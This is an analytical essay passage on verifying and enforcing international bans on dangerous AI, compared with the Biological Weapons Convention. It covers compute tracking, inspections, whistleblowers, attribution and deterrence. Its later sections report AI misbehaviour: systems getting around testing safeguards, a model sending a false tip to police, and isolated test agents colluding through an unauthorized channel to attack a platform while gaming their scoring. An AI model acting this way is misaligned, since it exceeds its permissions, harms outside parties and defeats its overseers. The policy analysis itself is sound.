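- predicting that someone will commit a crime from a profile alone;
- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
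- reading people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons;
- manipulating people, or exploiting their age or disability, in ways that cause serious harm.

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On 2 December 2026, a further ban took effect on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or undresses people in photographs, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Child sexual abuse material was among the Call's examples, so one red line became law before the deadline, though only in Europe.

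The Act does not ban mass surveillance as such. Police may use live facial recognition in public places for purposes such as finding an abducted child or preventing a terrorist attack. The Act also exempts military, defense and national security uses, so the states that accepted its bans left out their armies and intelligence services, which an arms treaty would have to bind.

The rest of the world has a broader but nonbinding rule. In 2021 UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The Call's organizers cite this as evidence of consensus, but the United States was not a member at the time. It is hard to find a government that gave up a surveillance system because of the recommendation.

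A state that watches its own citizens mainly harms people inside its borders, so other governments have less reason to enforce a ban on surveillance than a ban on biological weapons, which threaten neighboring states. Courts and regulators can enforce a surveillance ban inside the European Union, but a treaty between rival states would have no equivalent bodies to enforce it.

### AI that its makers cannot control

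The most ambitious proposal is to stop anyone from building AI that humans could not control. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A year later several of the groups behind the Call for red lines made a more specific request. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, until it can be done safely. Companies already set their own thresholds for this and judge whether they have crossed them. The groups want governments to turn these into a common threshold that someone independent can verify.

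No government has proposed a ban of this kind to other states. The leaders who signed the September call cited recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real systems, but they responded by asking for tests and standards.

A purpose test is of little use against uncontrollable AI, because nobody intends to lose control of an AI system. The closest parallel in the history of biological weapons is the accidental anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. The BWC made the weapons work behind the leak illegal, but it has no rules on how safely a laboratory must handle anthrax. A ban on uncontrollable AI would have to limit what people may build whatever their motives, and the rules for nuclear reactors would be a more useful model for that than Article I.

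### Where arms control is hardest

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a way to compare these proposals in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They note that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, so dual use alone cannot explain why states control some weapons and not others. They look instead at distinguishability, which is how easily outsiders can tell military versions of a technology from civilian ones, and integration, which is how deeply the technology is embedded in military organizations and civilian life.

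Distinguishability determines how closely states have to monitor one another. A satellite can recognize a missile silo but not a weapons laboratory. Integration determines how much that monitoring reveals. Inspectors at a few isolated uranium plants learn little about the rest of a country's economy, but when a technology is used in thousands of factories, laboratories and bases, thorough inspection exposes commercial and military secrets.

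On this argument, states can have a verified agreement only if governments will tolerate enough access for inspectors to detect a breach. Poor distinguishability raises the access inspectors need, and deep integration lowers the access governments will tolerate. When a technology has both features, no level of access is both enough for detection and acceptable to governments. Vaynman and Volpe call this the dead zone, and biotechnology falls in it. This fits the record of the BWC, whose parties agreed on a ban but never on inspections.

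The table applies these two criteria to the proposed AI bans, which Vaynman and Volpe did not rate. For an AI ban, visibility has to mean how easily outsiders can tell prohibited activity from permitted activity, because some permitted activity is also military. The last two columns cover factors outside their framework that also affect whether states will accept a ban.

| Proposed ban | Visibility of a breach | Civilian integration | Military demand | Who holds the capability |
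|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, for comparison | Low: medicine and weapons work use the same equipment | High | Low in most countries | Two to four suspected state programs; many laboratories have the basic skills |
| Autonomous weapons | Low: the weapon is visible, but its degree of autonomy is not | Medium: armies use civilian drones, chips and software | High | Many armed forces and their suppliers |
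| AI control of nuclear launch | Very low: the systems are secret | Very low | Low for the launch decision, high for warning and planning | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| AI-aided design of pathogens | Very low | Very high | Low among states; unknown among small groups | Universities, drug companies, AI developers |
| Mass surveillance | Low: cameras are visible, but the analysis is not | High | High, chiefly from police and intelligence services | Most governments and the companies that supply them |
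| AI beyond human control | Medium: outsiders can see large data centers, but not what a model can do | High | High for powerful AI, none for losing control of it | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |

AI-aided pathogen design and mass surveillance are clearly in the dead zone, and autonomous weapons are at its edge. An armed drone is easier to recognize than a weapons laboratory, but the same drone can fly with or without a human choosing its targets, and the difference may be a software setting. To check this, an inspector would need access to code that an army would rather not show.

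Nuclear launch has almost no civilian side, so inspections would not burden companies. States would still reject them, because inspections would expose their most closely guarded systems. The 2024 statement will therefore probably remain a promise that nobody can check, though it may hold anyway because few leaders want to break it.

Whether a ban on uncontrollable AI falls in the dead zone depends on how negotiators word it. A ban on models with dangerous abilities would fall there, because testers would have to examine the models themselves. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to monitor, but it would cover harmless models and miss small dangerous ones. BWC negotiators faced a similar choice in the 1990s, when Russia proposed lists of agents and quantities.

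### What AI shares with biology

The strongest similarity is that hostile and peaceful work look the same for most of their development. The techniques that recognize a tumor in a scan can recognize a person in a crowd. Banning work by its purpose would suit AI as it suited biology, but someone would again have to judge intent. An army could say that an AI system plans attacks only to learn how to stop them, and American officials defended their copy of a Soviet germ bomblet with a similar argument.

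Civilian work also provides cover, as medicines did for Biopreparat. AI companies normally have lawful products, and their staff may not know who uses a model or for what. The Soviet program needed false stories to keep its own scientists ignorant, but in AI the ordinary commercial distance between developers and customers can have the same effect without anyone planning it.

AI is in one way harder to ban than biological weapons, which are a distinct class of arms, because it is used in many military systems, from missile guidance to logistics. A general ban on "AI weapons" would cover much of a modern army, and no major power would consider it. Serious proposals therefore concern particular uses, each of which needs its own definition. Such definitions can be hard to write. So far, it has been easier to win support for "meaningful human control", the phrase the Red Cross uses for weapons,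 than to define it.

### What AI does not share with biology

The Soviets could hide their biological weapons program inside ordinary-looking buildings, but training a frontier AI model requires an enormous amount of computing on specialized chips. The cluster of 100,000 chips that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis in 2024 needed about 150 megawatts of electricity, roughly as much as 120,000 American homes, and companies have since planned far larger sites. Sites this large are hard to hide from satellites or the local power company.

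Fujimoto and Benz take the opposite view of AI's visibility. Drawing on a 2023 article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, they contrast nuclear weapons, which need extensive infrastructure, with AI, which advances in "small laboratories and computing clusters". Both views of AI are accurate, but they describe different stages. A developer needs a huge site to train the most capable models, but can then copy a finished model at almost no cost. Running a model, or adapting a small one for a drone, takes far less equipment. Visible compute would therefore help to enforce a limit on building frontier AI, but would do little to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Outsiders who can see the compute also learn only that a company is training something, just as photographs of the Stepnogorsk weapons plant showed only that the Soviet Union had built something.

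Private companies lead in AI, while states ran every major biological weapons program. Fujimoto and Benz see this as an obstacle, because competing companies may give too little weight to national interests. A ban would certainly have to bind firms, which took no part in the 1972 negotiations. In Paris, firms signed alongside governments as though they were parties to a treaty. American drug companies, for which inspections were a side issue, helped defeat the BWC protocol in 2001. AI companies would have more at stake, since some bans would restrict their main product.

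Yet the lead that private companies hold in AI also makes some violations harder to keep secret. Unlike Soviet weapons scientists, employees of an AI company can resign, talk to reporters or sue, and the Paris signatories promised secure channels for whistleblowers. This advantage is smaller in China and shrinks wherever the work moves into classified programs.

The most important difference between military AI and biological weapons is demand. Nixon's civilian advisers thought germ weapons were of little use, and military AI has few such skeptics. Armed forces already use AI in targeting, and arms manufacturers are forming partnerships with AI companies. AI that sorts intelligence or guides drones is useful every day, and a state can benefit from it in secret, whereas a germ arsenal can deter other states only if they know about it.

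The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, shows how strong the demand for such uses is. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that treats it as a danger to military systems.

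Anthropic went to court, and in August 2026 a federal court in California held that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

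The dispute does not prove that the Pentagon plans to do either of the things Anthropic wanted to rule out. Officials said that it did not, and any government might refuse to let a supplier decide what its army may do. Bessent's account of the Trump-Xi understanding, two months after the ruling, is consistent with that reading, since the administration was willing to state a principle that it would interpret for itself. But a red line would permanently take away the freedom of action that the Pentagon went to court to keep. In 2026 the American government would not accept two limits from one of its own contractors, whereas in 1969 it had unilaterally given up a whole class of weapons.

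### Is the BWC a poor model?

The Call's organizers cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the BWC, both agreed during the Cold War, as evidence that rivals can cooperate. Critics replied that the BWC is a bad example because it had no verification and the Soviet Union expanded its weapons program while signing it. One organizer acknowledged the problem and said it is why the Call asks for verification and enforcement. That is a fair defense of the Call, but it leaves the BWC as a precedent only for getting rivals to sign a treaty.

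A better defense is that few states now seek biological weapons. The number of known programs has fallen since the late 1970s, as Cross and Carus found, even though the most powerful violator went unpunished. On this view, a ban can work without catching violators if it makes the activity shameful enough that most governments never start.

It is uncertain how much credit the treaty deserves. If Cross and Carus are right that the weapons' uselessness matters more than the norm against them, the BWC recorded a judgment that most governments had already made. The taboo may still have helped a little, for instance by keeping curious officials from writing proposals, but this effect can't be measured because proposals never made leave no record.

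The defense therefore works best for AI bans that states already have little wish to break, especially the ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. It works badly for autonomous weapons and surveillance, which many governments want. AI-aided pathogen design is a mixed case, because the BWC's record concerns states, while the newer fear is about small groups that are not parties to the treaty.

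Uncontrollable AI does not fit either group. No government wants it, but governments and companies badly want more capable systems that might turn out to be uncontrollable, and they disagree about how close those systems are. The Soviet generals who doubted biological weapons at least knew what they were being asked to buy, while an official deciding whether to permit the next AI model may not know, even after tests, whether it is a system the ban was meant to stop.

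## How could a breach of an AI ban be detected and traced?

Most research on verifying AI agreements focuses on training frontier models, because outsiders can see and count much of what goes into it. A police force that runs banned surveillance software, or an army that lets a drone choose its own targets, may need only a few computers and a model that anyone can download. Such breaches would have to be discovered through records, purchases, accidents and witnesses, as the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programs were.

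### Training runs that need thousands of chips

Baker, Kulp and colleagues set out one of the most detailed plans in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper for the American research institute RAND. The plan covers only computing work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. It would succeed only if verifiers could confirm that declared work took place as described, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centers were doing nothing else on a large scale, and that no data centers were hidden.

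Baker and colleagues' plan has six largely independent layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence, which depend on people. They treat satellite images and searches for hidden sites as supplements because neither is sufficient on its own.

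Verifiers would first need to know who has advanced chips. A register would list each one from the factory onward, with its owner and location. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and concludes that tracking new chips is feasible because so few firms make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their circuits. These companies could also confirm orders, as Iraq's suppliers did for UNSCOM.

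Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that others could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Such a gap is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that anyone is hiding chips. UNSCOM could not account for many Iraqi items, some of which no longer existed.

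A register of chip owners would expose fairly little. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. No international register exists, but the United States may soon require something similar for the chips it exports. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to confirm the location of advanced chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The industry's trade association called these methods "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, the leading chip designer, privately told a sponsor of the bill that it could build the tracking technology, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

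The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The act would cover only chips sent abroad. A treaty register would also have to include chips in American data centers, which the United States might be less willing to report.

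The signal method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers a trusted computer. Data travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometers of the computer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this method as highly effective and not intrusive, though nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. The method can show that a chip is probably in the right country, but not what the chip is doing there.

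Satellite images can reveal large data centers. A data center with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip released in 2022, draws 10 megawatts. It can fit into a building of 2,000 square meters, but it needs large cooling equipment that is rare on buildings so small. The air filtration planned for Iraq's Al Hakam factory was a similar clue. One classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten describe identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites are harder to identify because they use the same kind of cooling as hospitals and hotels.

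Satellites can observe data centers without anyone's permission and reveal few secrets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database built from satellite images, permits and other open sources. The database began with 13 large American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. But in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it or how much they use it. Electricity records are also ambiguous, since a steady 10-megawatt load could also come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and a government would have to let outsiders see the records.

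Whether satellites are enough depends on how much computation a treaty allows for a training run. Four of the eight proposals would ban runs above a certain number of operations, but their limits range from 10^24 to 10^27. If 10,000 chips each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would take about eight years to reach the highest limit and less than three days to reach the lowest. A verifier who can find every 10-megawatt site could therefore police the highest limit fairly well, but much smaller sites could reach the lowest. Koopmanschap and Barten add that any limit will have to fall over time, because better algorithms produce the same abilities with less computing.

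Declarations would give verifiers something to compare with what they see. Owners of large groups of chips would report what they have, and users would report what they did with it. Reports of use would be much more sensitive, because they would include a company's models, data and code. No treaty requires either kind of declaration. An implausible declaration could itself be useful, as Iraq's story about its growth media was to UNSCOM. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations.

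On-site inspection is the most familiar check, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now. Inspectors can compare the serial numbers of a sample of chips with a register and confirm that the machines work. But inspections are intrusive, need many staff and cannot monitor a site continuously. Avellar and Grunewald also cite a 2026 case as evidence that inspectors can be deceived. In that case, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The most demanding audits would combine surprise visits, hardware tests and continuous monitoring, but these are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", according to a study quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

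Inspectors at a data center would also see less evidence than the British and American teams who visited Soviet laboratories. The test chambers at Obolensk were themselves evidence, but a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a medical model or a banned one.

The technical layers therefore try to record what the chips compute. An AI chip could sign a certificate stating which model, code and data produced a result. Nvidia, Huawei and others have built or announced some of the security features this requires, and the UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues doubt that today's versions would withstand attack by a determined government. Replacing 4 million H100 chips with more secure ones would cost about $120 billion, at $30,000 each.

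Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers could add them to existing chips and design them solely for security. Some would copy a sample of the data passing between chips. Verifiers could then rerun parts of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust and see whether the results match, an idea that Yonadav Shavit developed in 2023. Power sensors would help them check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing a site has done, much as UNSCOM's material balance in Iraq checked whether declared uses accounted for known supplies.

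The devices would also bring verifiers close to an AI company's most valuable secrets. The designers hope to solve this by letting only a result such as "pass" or "fail" leave the site. If that works, a company could prove its compliance without showing a foreign visitor anything else, which would weaken the objection that helped to defeat the BWC protocol in 2001. But nobody has built a complete system. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise checks might need a sensor for every chip, which means making and installing millions, and devices that read all the traffic would require redesigning the hardware between chips.

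Even a perfect record of a training run might not show whether the model breaks a ban. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement exists for harmful AI. Experts could agree on exactly how a company trained its model and still disagree about whether humans can control it.

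### How often a flag would be wrong

A search for a few secret training runs among many ordinary data centers produces false alarms for the same reason that a search for secret weapons laboratories does. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatt. Suppose 1,000 data centers exceed 10 megawatts and two of them are secretly training a banned model. A check that catches 90 percent of violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of other sites would flag about two violators and 50 innocent sites. If the treaty instead covered 20,000 sites above 0.1 megawatt, still with two violators, the same check would flag about 1,000 innocent sites.

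| Independent checks a site has failed | Chance it is a violator, if 1,000 sites are covered | Chance it is a violator, if 20,000 sites are covered |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Two | 39% | 3% |
| Three | 92% | 37% |

The number of violators and the error rates are invented. With these figures, covering 20 times as many sites cancels out the benefit of roughly one round of checks. The real loss would be larger because satellites and power records also become less accurate as sites get smaller.

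The checks also have to be independent. A satellite image and an electricity bill both mainly show how large a site is, so failing both is little more evidence of a breach than failing one. A device on the chips and a report from an employee would add more evidence, because they can be wrong for different reasons.

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in steps, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation and closer monitoring, and finally a temporary shutdown of the chips. Article V of the BWC provides for consultations, which match the first step, but the treaty offers very little beyond that.

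### Breaches that need few chips

Checks on compute reveal little about breaches of most of the other proposed bans, because running a finished model takes far less equipment than training it. When a developer publishes a model for download, nobody has a list of the copies. A register of chips might show that a police force owns some, but not that it uses them to follow political opponents.

Even a ban on AI research would be hard to monitor this way. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical advances behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favors a halt to the most advanced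 AI work, so he has little reason to exaggerate how hard a halt would be to verify.

Scher lists 28 measures that might help, and many of them involve people and documents rather than chips. Inspectors could interview researchers, station auditors in companies or use AI to screen a company's code for banned work. Scientists usually write down their ideas and experiments, so a search warrant could uncover those records. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a right to interview staff, and its members may demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. No member has ever demanded such an inspection, so it is uncertain how a powerful state would respond.

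For models that people use over the internet, the best evidence would be the provider's logs, which can show what someone asked a model to do, when they asked, and how the model answered. But logs also contain private conversations and business secrets, and the company or government that holds them may not want to share them. Investigators may then have to rely on records held by others, as Meselson's team did at Sverdlovsk. For AI, these might be a cloud company's bills or the logs of a computer that an AI system attacked.

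Incident reports would matter most for autonomous weapons. Outsiders cannot see a drone's software settings, but a strike leaves witnesses, wreckage and sometimes flight records. The epidemic in Sverdlovsk similarly exposed a secret laboratory. But investigators would first have to rule out the ordinary explanation that a human operator chose the target. In the yellow rain affair, American officials failed to rule out an ordinary explanation, bee droppings.

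Purchases offer earlier clues, because governments often buy cameras and surveillance software through contracts that leave records. A contract shows that a state could carry out mass surveillance but not that it does, just as UNSCOM's import records supported only the conclusion that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had made germs for weapons. Checks on buyers are also weak. Avellar and Grunewald give a low effectiveness rating to one such check, comparing a customer's stated use of chips with its line of business.

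A secret decision to let AI launch nuclear weapons might leave none of these kinds of evidence. There would be no public contract, and there might be no incident. Other governments would probably learn of it only from someone who had worked on the system.

### Employees who speak out

Insiders can help detect breaches of every proposed ban without new technology. Wasil and colleagues report that an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and international inspectors followed. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to use, unlike the technical layers of verification, but they cannot say how well such programs would work, which depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are.

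Developing a large AI model can involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 1,254 to an early version of Google's Gemini. If everyone who knows of a breach has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 287 people reports it is 76 percent. With 30 people, the number cleared to know the real purpose of the Soviet virus institute Vector, the chance is 14 percent. AI systems may reduce the number of people involved by taking over more of the research, although people will still have to build and run the data centers.

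Whether someone speaks out depends partly on the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to public safety or a breach of the act. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The protection from punishment covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would miss many engineers who might learn of a breach first. Under a treaty, other governments would also need to learn of the breach, and a report to the state attorney general or a federal agency does not reach them.

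Scher proposes stronger incentives for whistleblowers. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who expose financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The Soviet case supports offering asylum, because Pasechnik and Alibek both spoke out only after defecting. Asylum could also help engineers in Chinese or Russian military laboratories, whom no Californian law would protect.

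### Who was responsible

After finding a breach, investigators still have to establish which model acted, who was running it and whether anyone ordered it to act. Two incidents in 2026 involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, show what such evidence looks like.

In July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the delay "unacceptable". In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on other real websites, some run by government agencies, during tests and internal use. It described the effects as minimal.

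The tip did no known harm, but it shows why identifying the model can be slow. The police had the message but did not know that an AI system had written it, and Anthropic could have found out but had not yet noticed. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. That deadline does not help while an incident goes unnoticed, so a treaty would also need rules on how closely operators must monitor their systems.

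When a provider runs a model on its own computers, its logs can link an act to a particular model and customer account. A downloaded model is harder to trace because thousands of people may have identical copies. Even if investigators knew which model was used, they would still have to work out who ran it from payments, network records or the computer itself. The chip certificates that Baker and colleagues describe could one day prove which model produced a result, but only on chips that issue them.

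Responsibility may also be split between a cloud company, its customer and the government of the country where the computers are. Baker and colleagues suggest using a duty to report violations to help establish who is responsible. A cloud company or host government would normally notice a violation on its own computers or territory before an international inspector could. If it reports the violation, suspicion falls on the user, and if it doesn't, it may be complicit. But after delays like the one in Philadelphia, a failure to report might also mean that nobody had looked.

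The hardest thing to prove is whether anyone ordered the act. In another July incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them. Outsiders can reach conclusions this detailed only if the operator has kept records of its agents' actions and lets outsiders read them.

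The attack went beyond the agents' instructions, but that did not settle who was responsible. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The suit does not depend on showing that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. If a treaty prohibited only deliberate acts, a government could blame a malfunction and other states would struggle to prove otherwise. The State Department's approach to biological weapons, which counts an effort as a state program only if the country's leaders approved it, would create the same problem.

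Article IV of the BWC obliges governments to prevent banned activity anywhere under their control. An AI treaty could similarly hold a state responsible for the systems its agencies and companies run, whether or not anyone gave an order. Intent would then mainly affect how severely other states respond, and they could judge it partly by what the government did after it learned of the breach. Stopping the system and opening its logs would suggest a mistake. After the Sverdlovsk leak, by contrast, the Soviet authorities took away the hospital records and blamed infected meat.

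## What would give states reason to keep an AI ban?

Finding out who broke a ban deters nobody unless violators expect to suffer for it. Fred Iklé, who later directed the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" that governments thought too much about detecting violations and too little about what to do afterwards. He predicted that a violator would obstruct the inspectors, accuse the other side of cheating first or of inventing the evidence, or declare the agreement obsolete. Amanda Moodie Muldowney, who has served on American delegations to Biological Weapons Convention meetings, writes that Russia has used all of these tactics in the past decade. Her essay appears in Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues' *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

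### When cheating pays

Alva Myrdal's case for modest inspections relied on the chance of exposure alone, but an exposed cheat may still go unpunished. Let *p* now be the chance that other states punish a cheat, *G* the cheat's gain if they do not and *L* its loss if they do. By the same arithmetic as before, a state can expect to gain from cheating whenever *p* is below *G* / (*G* + *L*). If *G* is 10 and *L* is 40, the threshold is 0.2.

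A cheat is punished only if somebody detects the breach, the evidence convinces other governments, and those governments act. So *p* is the product of the chances of detection, proof and response. If these are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, *p* is 0.075, and a cheat can expect to gain 6.25. If the chance of a response rises to 0.9, *p* is 0.225, and the cheat can expect to lose 1.25.

Better detection cannot make up for a weak response. If the chance of proof is 0.5 and the chance of a response is 0.3, even perfect detection would raise *p* only to 0.15, and a state would still gain by cheating. These numbers are invented, but detection and eventual proof also led to no punishment after the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

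The threshold also rises when the people behind a program, like Ovchinnikov and Smirnov, would bear only part of the loss. If they receive the whole gain but bear a quarter of the loss, their *L* is 10 and the threshold is 0.5.

Officials who believe that a rival is cheating will also value the weapons more, because they expect to face the same weapons in a war. If this belief doubles *G*, the threshold rises to one-third. Such beliefs are often wrong. According to a study cited in the introduction to Bertherat and colleagues' collection, 18 of the 44 countries suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915 probably never had a program, and three only considered one.

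False alarms also weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. If other states wrongly punish an honest state 5 percent of the time, it can expect to lose 2. To deter cheating, the expected loss from it must then be more than 2, which raises the threshold to 0.24.

| Situation | Gain (*G*) | Loss (*L*) | Cheating pays if the chance of punishment is below | Does a 22.5% chance deter? |
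|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 40 | 20% | Yes |
| Deciders bear a quarter of the loss | 10 | 10 | 50% | No |
| Deciders believe a rival is cheating | 20 | 40 | 33% | No |
| Both of these | 20 | 10 | 67% | No |
| Honest states face wrongful punishment 5% of the time | 10 | 40 | 24% | No |
| Cheats also forfeit benefits worth 40 | 10 | 80 | 11% | Yes |

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

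Letting other states inspect would make cheating easier to detect, but governments often refuse. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, using a model in which one state might arm while another monitors it. The monitored state has to be open enough for the other to detect cheating. But if inspectors learn too much about its weaknesses, the other state may prefer to exploit them by attacking or building up its own forces. A deal with inspections is possible only if some level of openness would reveal cheating without creating that danger.

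Suppose that openness runs from 0 to 1, and that the monitoring state needs at least 0.6 to trust the deal. If anything above 0.8 would endanger the monitored state, the two can agree on a level between 0.6 and 0.8. If the danger begins at 0.4, no level is acceptable to both, even though both would be better off with a deal.

In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. They could make the inspections as thorough as necessary, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

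Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several periods. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to be sure Germany remained weaker, while Britain resisted them because they might reveal its own military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the time covered large warships, which governments could count through ordinary spying. Most Cold War agreements likewise limited weapons that each side could monitor on its own. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles included inspections because both governments had come to think they would reveal relatively little.

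Their reading of Iraq is more open to question. They argue that Saddam obstructed the most intrusive inspections because he feared that the United States would use the information to overthrow him, not because he had something to hide. That fear may explain his obstruction in the later 1990s, when Iraq had no active weapons programs. It cannot fully explain his obstruction before 1995, when he was hiding a biological program.

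Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts no deal when states cannot monitor one another well enough and will not accept inspections. The BWC does not fit this prediction well. It exists because the United States had already lost interest in biological weapons. Coe and Vaynman set aside states that would not arm even without a deal, since they need no agreement to restrain them. The BWC joined such a state to the Soviet Union, which was strongly tempted to arm and, as the theory would predict, did so when nobody could monitor it.

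Of the proposed AI bans, a limit on giant training runs most resembles the warship agreement. Other states can find large data centers from outside, so they would need less access to the sites. Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s, but it did so openly, so its rivals knew they had to respond. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets is closer to Coe and Vaynman's contrasting example, cyber weapons, which are hard to distinguish from civilian software.

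They expect inspections to be safest where civilian companies own the sites and have no part in national security. The big American AI developers are civilian companies, but some also supply the military, so an inspector looking for a banned model might learn about a permitted military one. Devices that report only "pass" or "fail" would reduce this risk if engineers can make them work.

A complete ban also needs closer monitoring than a limit. Coe and Vaynman point out that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to monitor than a cap of zero, because a few secret weapons matter more when nobody else has any. The same would apply to a ban on AI above a certain level of ability, since a state that secretly broke it might be the only one with such a system.

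### A treaty that has inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the inspectors that the BWC lacks, and states have still broken it. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The treaty's inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), have verified the destruction of all 27 production plants that Syria declared, according to OPCW (2026).

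But the inspectors could not confirm that the declaration was complete. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) recounts that Syrian forces attacked civilians with sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in 2024, the new government arranged 32 visits for the inspectors and gave them more than 60,000 pages of documents. The inspectors found a large undeclared cache, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that anyone will ever produce a completely accurate declaration. The government has since begun destroying chemical weapons materials, the first such work on Syrian territory in over a decade, according to L'Orient Today (2026).

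Inspectors and investigators therefore did much to detect and prove the Syrian violations, but the response was weak. Russia vetoed Security Council attempts to condemn or sanction Syria, and voted against renewing the mandate of the team that was identifying the attackers. In 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights, a first for any member, and Newsday reports that they restored those rights this year. The United States launched airstrikes after both the 2017 and 2018 attacks. The first strikes did not prevent the second attack, perhaps because a government fighting for survival highly valued any weapon that helped it.

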